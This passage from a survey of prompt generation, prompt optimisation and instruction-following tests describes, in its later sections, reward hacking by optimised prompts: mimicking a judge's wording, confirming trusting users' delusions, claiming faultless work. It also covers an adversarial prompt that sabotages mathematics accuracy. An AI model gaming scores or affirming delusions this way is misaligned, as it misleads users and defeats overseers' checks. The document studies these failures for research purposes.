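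Work on writing prompts from unlabelled inputs is growing, but little of it combines a few of the user's own examples with many unlabelled inputs to write a prompt the user can read. The tests mostly use questions with agreed answers, so they provide hardly any evidence about individual preferences.

### Training a model to follow short principles

Two other methods change a model's weights instead of writing a prompt for the task. They are relevant because they test how much a short specification can achieve when the model already has the right concepts.

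The first is SAMI, which Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*. One model writes principles and their opposites, such as "be concise" and "be long-winded". The model being trained then answers the same query under different sets of principles. Training makes each answer more likely under the principles that produced it than under the alternatives, which raises the mutual information between principles and answers.

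Suppose there are two sets of principles, and an answer written under the first is twice as probable under that set as under the second. Its probability under the first set is then 4/3 of the average over both sets, so it contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. If the answer were impossible under the second set, it would contribute the maximum of one bit.

After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B, a small model, gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's in 66 per cent of comparisons on requests for help and 77 per cent on potentially harmful requests. SAMI also worked on principles not used in training. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on fifteen principles for summaries and tested it on five others. When it reasoned first about how to apply the principles, the trained model won 67 per cent of comparisons with the original, almost the same as its 68 per cent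 on the training principles.

The model needs at least a weak connection between a principle and the right behaviour before training starts. A principle can also leave a lot unspecified. When someone asked how to pick a lock, the original Mistral-7B gave instructions, while the trained version said that picking locks is illegal in most places and recommended a locksmith. The judge may count this answer as harmless, but someone locked out of their own shed might not find it helpful.

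### Finding labels the model already agrees with

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, present an Anthropic method that has a model label its own training data. The method searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict each other. For example, marking "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true makes it easier to predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is true as well, because both fit one idea of harmlessness. The score for a set of labels is

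U = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions).

Each log probability measures how well the model predicts one label from all the others, and α sets how much weight this gets. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could give every item the same label, which would make each label easy to predict. On comparisons of chatbot replies, this almost always happened when the penalty was left out.

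The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label that seems most likely given the others, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it may also keep a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the final labels. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models in per cent.

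| Task | Labels from this method | Comparison labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels) | 65.2 |

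Wen and colleagues were suspicious that their results were so close to those with correct labels, so they repeated the experiments with the labels removed from the files, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, using a one-sentence task description that said one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than another. Another Anthropic model judged the assistant to be as good on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding.

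The researchers then built a task that the method could not solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". The model, which was not told about this preference, did no better than guessing when it judged which poem was better. The unlabelled poems give no evidence of such an unusual taste, but the person could state it in a prompt in half a dozen words.

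A short phrase such as "helpful and harmless" can therefore achieve a lot when the model has already learned a concept close to the one the user means. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the pretrained model acts as a prior, a starting estimate of which behaviours are plausible together. This prior helps with common concepts but not with one person's love of the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the accompanying blog post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, says that a human still has to write a task description or constitution, because the method gives only limited control over the model's behaviour. The method also doesn't work with long inputs, since many examples have to fit into the context window at once.

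### Labels as a proxy

Unsupervised elicitation partly answers Wentworth's objection that labels point to a proxy, because it leaves the labellers and their mistakes out of training. The test with blog posts is good evidence for this because the bloggers had stated their own gender, so answers could be checked without relying on annotators. Five annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time on the test posts, while the model reached almost 80 per cent.

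The comparison of chatbot replies has no such standard. Its test answers are the majority votes of four people, so the score of 68.0 measures agreement with those votes. If the four people tend to mistake confidence for helpfulness, a model that makes the same mistake will score better.

Even without labellers, the model's own concept of what the task description means is still a proxy for what the user wants. The two are probably very close for mathematics, but the model's concept of "helpful" might include free inspections. Wen and colleagues say that people must still check whether the model interprets a constitution as they intended. A small difference between the model's concept and the user's could matter far more in the much more powerful systems that Wentworth had in mind, and none of these experiments measures that.

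The sun poems suggest that the bicycle shop owner's five example replies are most useful where the shop differs from others, for instance if it charges for inspections or refuses to repair a certain brand. The model will thank customers politely without an example. The inbox shows how often customers raise a subject, but only the owner knows whether the shop's policy on it is unusual.

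## Searching for a better prompt with a score

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop has answered 60 old emails and has some way of giving any new reply a score from 0 to 1. A program can then try many prompts and keep whichever leads to the best replies. Most prompt optimisers work roughly like this:

1. Divide the examples into three sets: one for finding faults, one for choosing between prompts and one for a final test.
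2. Start with a prompt, such as the owner's one-line request.
3. Run the prompt on a few examples from the first set and score the outputs.
4. Show a model the prompt and the outputs that scored badly, and have it write a revised prompt.
5. Score the revised prompt on the second set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, and keep the prompt that scored best on the second set.
7. Run that prompt once on the third set.

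The sets must be separate because a revised prompt could quote an email on which the earlier prompt failed, along with the owner's reply. The revised prompt would then do perfectly on that email without improving on any other.

### From APE to GEPA

The first optimisers of this kind used only part of the loop. APE, from 2022, needs no starting prompt. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model reads a few inputs with their correct outputs and suggests several instructions that might connect them. APE then tries them all and keeps the best. OPRO, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, also shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. The model can see from the scores which prompts did well, but not what went wrong with the others, so later optimisers such as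 ProTeGi and TextGrad have a model criticise the failures in words.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach further. One of its tests uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. A program searches once, summarises what it finds, and has a model write a second search query. The starting prompt for writing the second query only named the input and output fields. GEPA turned it into about a page of advice. The new prompt says that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and that the second should look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the question. In one of its examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the model should search for the region.

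GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the original. In each round, it takes one prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of examples. It records a trace of each run, which consists of the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The scoring function returns a score and, where possible, text explaining it, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria. A model then reads the prompt, traces, scores and explanations, works out which instructions caused the problems, and rewrites the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflection. If the program uses several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn, one per round.

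GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and adds it to the pool only if it scores higher than the old one. It then scores the new prompt on every example in a separate selection set. GEPA uses these scores to choose which prompts to revise next, as in this invented case with four emails.

| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
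| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

GEPA considers revising every prompt that has the best score on at least one email, whereas an optimiser that always revised the prompt with the highest average would work only on A. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every email and better on two. It keeps B, despite its lower average, because B is the only prompt that handles the third email well. A is best on three emails and B on one, so GEPA picks A for the next revision with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. In a test on four tasks, choosing prompts this way gave an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always revising the best prompt so far. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

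### What GEPA gained, and at what cost

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model answer each question several times, scores the answers, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. The table shows test scores with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task. A run means executing the program once and scoring the result.

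| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

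GEPA scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on average. Most of its runs were on the selection set, and it needed only 79 to 737 runs on the examples it learned from. On IFBench, it found its final prompt after 678 runs in total, about a thirty-fifth of the number allowed for GRPO.

GRPO had barely learned anything on HotpotQA, though, and it made the model slightly worse on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other researchers train with up to hundreds of thousands of runs, so the comparison is good evidence that GEPA learns quickly from a small number of runs, but weak evidence about what happens with many more. GRPO beat GEPA by six points on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to fewer than two problems.

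With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad, the best of the older optimisers, reached 59.1. The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, raised its average to 62.0. Much of their content must therefore be about the tasks rather than specific to one model.

The starting prompt can matter a great deal. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that began with a defective prompt. GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. The paper's own method, which tests several explanations of the failures side by side and sometimes restarts from scratch, reached 87.57 per cent from the same prompt.

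### Where the information about the user comes from

A prompt optimiser can get more information about the user from the examples and the score, which an expander given only a short request doesn't have. For HotpotQA, GEPA started with a prompt that only named some fields and turned it into a page of advice. The added detail came from questions with known answers.

When the owner of the bicycle shop picks the better of two replies, the choice supplies at most one bit of information, while a comment can supply much more. A low score for a reply that offers a free inspection doesn't show whether the tone, the length or the offer was at fault, but the comment "we charge for inspections" identifies the offer as the problem. GEPA can use comments like this, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest storing human graders' explanations alongside the examples.

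If the model that scores the prompts has read only the owner's one-line request, then by the data-processing inequality its scores add no information about this owner, however long the search runs. A short specification is therefore enough only if someone has also supplied a good score.

Supplying the score is often most of the work. Researchers test optimisers on mathematics largely because the score there is just whether the answer is right. Yang and colleagues' requirements-aware optimisers needed a validator for every requirement. An owner who writes validators for customer emails has still written a long specification, but as a list of checks instead of a prompt.

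### When a score can't tell prompts apart

Even a correct score may give an optimiser little guidance. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write system prompts and rewarded it according to how well a second copy of the model did with them. The prompts improved steadily on IFBench but not at all on AIME. GEPA's prompts didn't improve on AIME either when the researchers tried it with the same small model.

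They explain this by splitting the variation in scores into two parts, one from real differences between the prompts and one from luck, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a prompt leads to a correct answer with probability p, and the optimiser tries it M times on one question, the measured success rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/M. Suppose one prompt succeeds half the time and another 60 per cent of the time. With eight attempts each, both measured rates have a standard deviation of more than 17 percentage points, so the worse prompt will often look better. The variation from real differences between prompts was much larger than the variation from luck on IFBench, but smaller on AIME.

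More attempts reduce the effect of luck, but averaging over more questions can hide real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80 per cent of the time and a second problem 20 per cent of the time, and prompt B does the reverse. Either problem alone would clearly separate the prompts, but both average 50 per cent. Gao and colleagues found that differences cancel in this way on AIME, where different problems favour different prompts. They therefore train only on the few questions where candidate prompts differ most, two by default. A system prompt trained on two AIME problems from 2024 also helped on other reasoning tests and with a larger model.

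Two examples may be enough for general advice on how to reason, since it applies to any problem, but they could hardly be enough for the bicycle shop, whose prompt also has to include the warranty policy.

### Why the best prompt can look strange

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why is prompting hard?*, give a reason to be cautious about reading a successful prompt as an explanation of what the model needed, as people often do. They replaced the language model with small models that predict coin flips, so that they could try every possible prompt up to a certain length. There are 65,534 possible prompts of 1 to 15 flips.

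One experiment trained a model on sequences of coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best prompt for making the model predict flips of the 70 per cent coin is all heads, rather than the more obvious sequence with about 70 per cent heads. Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 per cent coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Five heads give odds of about 525 to 1, while four heads and a tail give only about 56 to 1. The all-heads prompt works because the training data included no coin that always lands heads, so the 70 per cent coin is the closest match.

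It would also be hard to find by copying examples of the task, since the 70 per cent coin produces five heads in a row only 17 per cent of the time.

The best prompt looks even less sensible when the task is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, which was not in the model's training. To predict 60 per cent, the model has to favour the 70 per cent coin over the 20 per cent coin by odds of 4 to 1. A prompt of a single head gives odds of 3.5 to 1 and a prediction of 58.9 per cent for the next flip. A longer prompt of three heads and two tails, which is exactly 60 per cent heads, gives a less accurate prediction of 62.9 per cent. The flips being predicted also shift the odds as they arrive. Wenliang and colleagues found that the length of the best prompt went up and down with no obvious pattern as the sequence to be predicted got longer.

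They could explain most of these oddities because they knew the training data. When the training coins covered every bias evenly and the sequences were long enough, the best prompt did have roughly the expected share of heads. Someone who prompts a commercial model can't see its training data, so they can't know which of these situations applies.

Trying every prompt didn't guarantee finding the best one either, because the search scored them on only a limited sample. Many prompts were almost equally good, so which one scored highest depended on chance. In some settings, a larger sample made the search less likely to pick the true best. This matters less to someone who only wants good results, because a nearly tied prompt works almost as well. But it means the winning prompt's wording may have no special significance.

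Coin-flip models are far simpler than chat models trained to follow instructions, and clear requests work much better on chat models than you would expect from these experiments. But if an optimiser's winning prompt begins by calling the model a professor, that doesn't show that the title helped it win.

### Whether optimisation beats a simple prompt

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, October 2026) compared an optimiser with simpler methods. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini, with 200 questions from each of six sets, which covered mathematics, logical fallacies, navigation, reading, social situations and facts. A plain instruction averaged 74.50 per cent correct. The other methods could also use 100, 200 or 300 solved examples.

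| Method | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed by all the examples | 76.92 | 77.83 | 76.92 |
| Instruction followed by the five examples most similar to the question | 75.75 | 77.25 | 78.33 |
| Optimised instruction, no examples | 74.08 | 74.25 | 74.00 |

The optimised instructions did worse than the plain one, by three to six answers out of 1,200. Adding examples to the prompt did better. Krazius and colleagues tested only whether the best method on each set of questions was significantly better than the second best, and it never was. Examples beat the plain instruction by up to 46 answers, but they did not test whether that difference was significant.

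Their optimiser was modest. It was their own version of an earlier method called PE2, and it made only three rounds of revisions. GPT-4o-mini, by then more than two years old, also wrote the revisions. Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite with GEPA. Its instructions beat those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that can also add solved examples, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. The team credits newer models' greater ability to follow instructions and reflect on mistakes.

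The starting prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Krazius and colleagues began with instructions that already described the task and the form of the answer, so an optimiser could add little. GEPA began with prompts that left out nearly everything, and its largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where a program has to gather evidence in several steps and the prompt can explain how. Someone who already has a clear instruction and some good examples should probably try adding the examples before running a search.

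### Prompts that exploit the score

An optimiser selects whatever raises the score, but a score never quite matches what the user wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits that difference to score highly.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software engineering case in which one model had to find and explain defects in code and another judged the explanations. One revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating the judge's vocabulary, though the optimiser had no information about the judge's sensitivity to certain words. From the score alone, this was indistinguishable from a real improvement, but Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the model's precision in identifying defects hadn't changed.

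The engineers then spent several rounds trying to improve the judge by tightening its definitions, capping the scores for known kinds of defect and adding checks, with little success. The only change that clearly helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised its agreement with the reference labels by 9.3 points. Even then, it matched them exactly only 51.85 per cent of the time.

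Keeping the prompt short doesn't prevent this problem. Wahi's toy example has five possible outputs. One is worthless but already appears half the time, and a faulty score rates it at 0.9. Wahi represents the prompt as a single number with a limited range, so it can change the system's behaviour only in a restricted way. Choosing the number with the best score still cuts the true average quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The calculation involves no language model, but a judge that gives generous replies high scores could encourage free inspections in the same way.

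Testing the winning prompt on new emails with the same judge would show whether it was overfitted to the old replies, but not whether it scored well by exploiting that judge's preferences. Wahi recommends a second, independent evaluator to check for this, but warns that the two judges may have the same preferences. Another precaution is to include a test case whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. A model that reasons normally should fail it, so a pass may mean the prompt is exploiting the test.

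### Exploits that people can read and delete

Reinforcement learning can also exploit a faulty score, and it stores what it learns in the weights, where nobody can simply read it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested whether a prompt optimiser would write its exploits into the prompt in plain words. They applied GEPA and reinforcement learning to three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards.

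- In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint.
- In the second, simulated users describe delusions, such as tiles that track them. Records of past conversations show whether each user trusts AI advice or checks it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
- In the third, the model builds chains of words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then has to criticise them. A grader reads the criticism, so the model earns more by claiming that its chain has no faults.

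A large majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. One prompt for the second task told the model to look through the user's history, contradict sceptical users and confirm the beliefs of trusting ones. The models trained by reinforcement learning exploited the reward about as often, but mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. In the second task, they very rarely mentioned that they were treating the two kinds of user differently. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks that a model can exploit without reasoning in writing, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

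They then had a model delete only the passages that described exploits. In general, exploitation became less frequent, the faulty reward fell, and the score for what the researchers really wanted rose. The useful advice in the prompts, such as how to structure a reply, still worked. Their post gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

A developer who finds a bad habit in a model's weights can't simply delete it, and usually has to train the model again and hope that nothing else changes. Reading a model's written reasoning can help detect a problem, but it only covers one answer at a time, and a habit that appears only on rare inputs may never come up. A system prompt is a single text that applies to every conversation, so someone can read all of it before any customer uses the model, compare it with the previous version, and restore that version if necessary.

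Using a readable prompt meant giving up some reward on two of the three tasks, where reinforcement learning earned more than any optimised prompt. Showing GEPA some answers from a model already trained on the task by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap.

A model may also exploit a reward even when the optimised prompt doesn't mention the exploit. If the model already does this without being told to, adding the instruction wouldn't improve the score, so the optimiser may leave it out. This happened in an early version of the word-chain task, where the model often left out the criticism from the start. Biddulph and Carroll had to word the request for criticism more strongly before they could run the test.

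Sometimes the deletions missed passages that caused exploitation indirectly. In one version of the first task, the hint was a fake grading script. The line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often, although it contains no instruction to copy. In the second task, advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse delusions. A careful reader might find these lines odd, and Biddulph and Carroll think a person could catch most of them.

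The reader also has to know what counts as an exploit. The researchers knew because they had planted the faults themselves, but an employee checking the bicycle shop's prompt might see nothing wrong with the free inspection.

A prompt can be easy to read and still have effects that people can't foresee without running it. For example, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it look for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The resulting prompt still describes the task correctly, but it also mentions that honey never spoils, that the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer.

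## Testing whether a generated prompt steers the model reliably

You can't tell how well a prompt works by reading it. Few people would guess that some facts about honey and dolphins could ruin a mathematics prompt, and the bicycle shop's expanded prompt may have weaknesses that are just as hard to see. One good reply shows only that the prompt can work. To find out how often it does, the owner has to run it on many emails and check every reply for the same things.

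### Turning the specification into checks

The owner first splits the specification into requirements that a reply can pass or fail separately. These must come from what the owner wants rather than from the expanded prompt, which may contain additions. If the expander added a free inspection, for example, replies that offer one could get full marks on a checklist based on its prompt. Each requirement then needs a checker, as in this invented list.

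| Requirement | Emails it applies to | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has at most 120 words | All | A program that counts words |
| It answers every question | Nearly all | A judge model |
| It gives no price that isn't on the price list | Those about cost | A program that looks up each price |
| It doesn't offer a free inspection | Those that describe a fault | A judge model |
| It sends warranty claims to the manufacturer | About 2 per cent | A judge model |

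A program is a better checker than a judge model wherever it can do the job, because judge models can be far too lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested answers that had to follow ten instructions at once. According to Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, a judge model rated 65.7 per cent of the answers fully correct, while a program rated only 21.3 per cent fully correct.

Judges can also be too strict. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, gave candidate judges answers that other models had written either to satisfy a rule or to break it. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, recognised 98.8 per cent of the violations but only 88.3 per cent of the compliant answers. With this judge, a prompt that the model follows 95 per cent of the time would score about 84 per cent. The researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, so a few of the judge's apparent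 errors may have been correct judgements.

The owner can measure a judge's errors by labelling perhaps 100 replies before looking at its verdicts. The sample should include plenty of bad replies, because if only two of the 100 offer a free inspection, the owner will learn almost nothing about how often the judge misses such offers.

### Choosing the emails and the comparisons

A random sample from the inbox shows how the prompt does on typical emails, but it will contain few warranty claims. The owner should test the 40 or so warranty emails as a separate group, along with invented cases that haven't come up yet, such as a customer who writes about two bicycles at once. Different wordings of the same email are also worth trying. Kutomanov describes a test that presented each task in several versions and gave a model credit only if it got all of them right. Even the most robust model, GPT-5,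 scored 18.3 per cent lower than on the usual test.

Each email should go through three prompts: the owner's one-line request, the expanded prompt, and one that a person wrote with reasonable care. If 99 per cent of replies thank the customer under all three, the expander's line about thanking made no measurable difference. If the handwritten prompt does as well as the expanded one, the owner may prefer the handwritten one because someone at the shop knows why each line is there.

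The owner should also run each email several times, because the model's output is partly random.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the model answers 150 emails about faults and never offers a free inspection. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 150 independent replies without a failure is (1 − p)^150. For p = 2 per cent this is just under 5 per cent, so the owner can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent. For other numbers of runs without a failure, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

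The same arithmetic applies to the judges that check responses. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) compared each of five judges with human labels on 60 responses and found no disagreements, but each judge's true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

Repeated runs on the same emails add less information than they seem to. If the owner runs 30 emails five times each, and success depends entirely on the email, the 150 runs count as 30. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5 per cent instead of 2. Kutomanov cites earlier work on related test questions, in which the correct margins of error were up to three times as large as those calculated as if the questions were unrelated.

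Comparing two prompts takes more runs than most people expect. To tell a compliance rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of runs needed for each prompt is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, at 80 per cent. For 85 and 90 per cent compliance, n is about 680. Running both prompts on the same emails can reduce the number needed. If 7.5 per cent of the emails succeed only with the better prompt and 2.5 per cent only with the worse one, about 310 emails are enough. If an owner tries two prompts on 20 emails and gets 17 good replies from one and 18 from the other, the result is almost no evidence about which prompt is better.

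Choosing the best of many prompts inflates its score. Suppose an optimiser produces 20 prompts that all have a true compliance rate of 85 per cent, and tests each one on 100 different emails. The highest score will be about 91 per cent on average, purely by luck. If the owner runs the winner on new emails, its score will fall back to around 85. The owner should therefore rely on a score from emails that weren't used to write or choose the prompt, though even this won't reveal whether the prompt exploits the judge.

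### What an average hides

If warranty claims make up 2 per cent of an inbox, a prompt that mishandles all of them and nothing else still scores about 98 per cent on a random sample. If it mishandles only half of them, a random sample of 150 emails has a 22 per cent chance of containing no failures, whereas a sample of 40 warranty emails would contain about 20. If the prompt handles all 40 correctly, its failure rate on warranty emails is probably below about 7 per cent, which is about 0.14 per cent of the whole inbox. It would take about 2,000 random emails to establish the same limit.

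An overall average also treats all failures as equally bad. With one prompt, 5 per cent of the model's replies might be slightly too long, and with another, 1 per cent might promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The second prompt has the better score, but the owner should choose the first. It makes more sense to set a separate limit for each kind of failure and reject any prompt that exceeds the limit for a serious one, however well it does on the others.

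Averaging over requirements can be just as misleading, because a reply that is likely to meet each requirement may still be unlikely to meet them all, as in the example with 20 requirements. The gap between these two probabilities widens as a prompt gets longer, so it matters a great deal for expanded prompts.

### Many instructions at once

The best-known test of this is IFScale. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included only 68 per cent of them.

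Newer models do far better on this test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 repeat. Three of the original models performed much as they had before, but current models included nearly all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at that length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed.

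Other tests on 2026 models were much less encouraging. In the unreviewed preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules covered the essay's length, paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed all of them.

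| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

These results conflict with Arize's less than they seem to, because the two tests measure success differently. Eliav's counts a response as a success only if it follows every rule. By that standard, a report that included 99 per cent of 5,000 required words would fail, because it would still be missing 50. If Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes were independent, its score of 23.8 per cent at 40 rules would mean that it followed each rule about 96.5 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the job, because a missing keyword may not matter in a report, but one broken rule may spoil an email.

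How reliably a model follows a rule also depends heavily on the type of rule. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o included required keywords 98 per cent of the time when that was its only instruction, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time. A keyword rule is met once the words appear anywhere in the response, whereas every sentence the model writes affects the count.

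Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used much harder rules, such as never using a certain letter or keeping every word within a certain length. The study gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 rules and used programs to check their answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules in more than half of its answers when given up to six rules, but not when given seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Having the model plan its answer first didn't help. Letting it correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two rules.

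Those limits are a poor guide to how many ordinary instructions a prompt can hold, since the models failed almost 30 per cent of the time with just one of these rules. Three models also often left out the tags marking where the answer began and ended, so the programs sometimes scored the models' working as well. But the results clearly show that an average can hide failure, since with eight rules the models followed each rule 41 per cent of the time on average but all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so making the model more reliable on each rule helps, but rearranging the rules or choosing different combinations does not.

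The evidence on layout is mixed. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), compliance depended on a rule's position in the list, and Claude and Gemini models did better on later rules. Vasileva found almost no effect of position. Eliav compared putting 160 rules in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message. The user's message was better by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and worse by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Headings and bullet points had no consistent advantage over plain text. To find the best layout, developers will have to test it on the model they use.

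Kutomanov proposes measuring each model's capacity by giving it rules for replacing words in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 such rules with 95 per cent accuracy, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. The aim is to measure any prompt's load in the same units, so that a developer could see how close it comes to a model's limit. So far the measurements cover only this one old model, and nobody has yet shown how many word replacements equal an instruction such as "be warm but don't promise anything".

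### When the user asks for something else

A system prompt also has to work when a user asks for something it forbids. The bicycle shop's prompt rules out advice on repairing brakes at home, and a customer will eventually ask for it. McCauley and colleagues built 499 test cases in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. In some, the system prompt bans a word and the user either asks the model to say it or makes a request that would naturally lead to it. They ran each of 32 model configurations five times on every case.

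On average, models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.1, but Qwen 3 235B reached only 60.4. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average across all models was 96.6 per cent, so most of the failures came from conflict between the two rather than from the difficulty of the task. Models followed limits on topic and opinion 93.8 per cent of the time, but followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2 per cent of the time.

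The wording of the rule mattered too. On a set of 99 conflicts, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3 per cent of the time. When the system prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override the rule, among other additions, they followed it 93.2 per cent of the time. This is one of the better arguments for expansion, since an expander can easily add such clauses to a short request. A third version also prescribed how to refuse, and the score fell to 85.0 per cent. To pass, models now had to give that refusal as well as follow the rule, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean they broke the rule more often.

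Models do much worse when the system prompt and the user set different tasks, such as a summary and a translation. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), six open models gave exactly the response the system prompt required in only 9.7 to 55.0 per cent of cases. The researchers sorted failures by whether the model had missed one of the tasks, chosen the wrong one, or chosen correctly but failed to carry it out. The last kind was the most common for eight of the nine models they analysed. Stating which instruction takes priority wouldn't prevent those failures, because the model has already chosen the right task.

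### Long conversations and agent tasks

Many tests stop after one reply, but a system prompt applies to the entire conversation. Canaverde and colleagues simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with rules taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or being snarky in every response. They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

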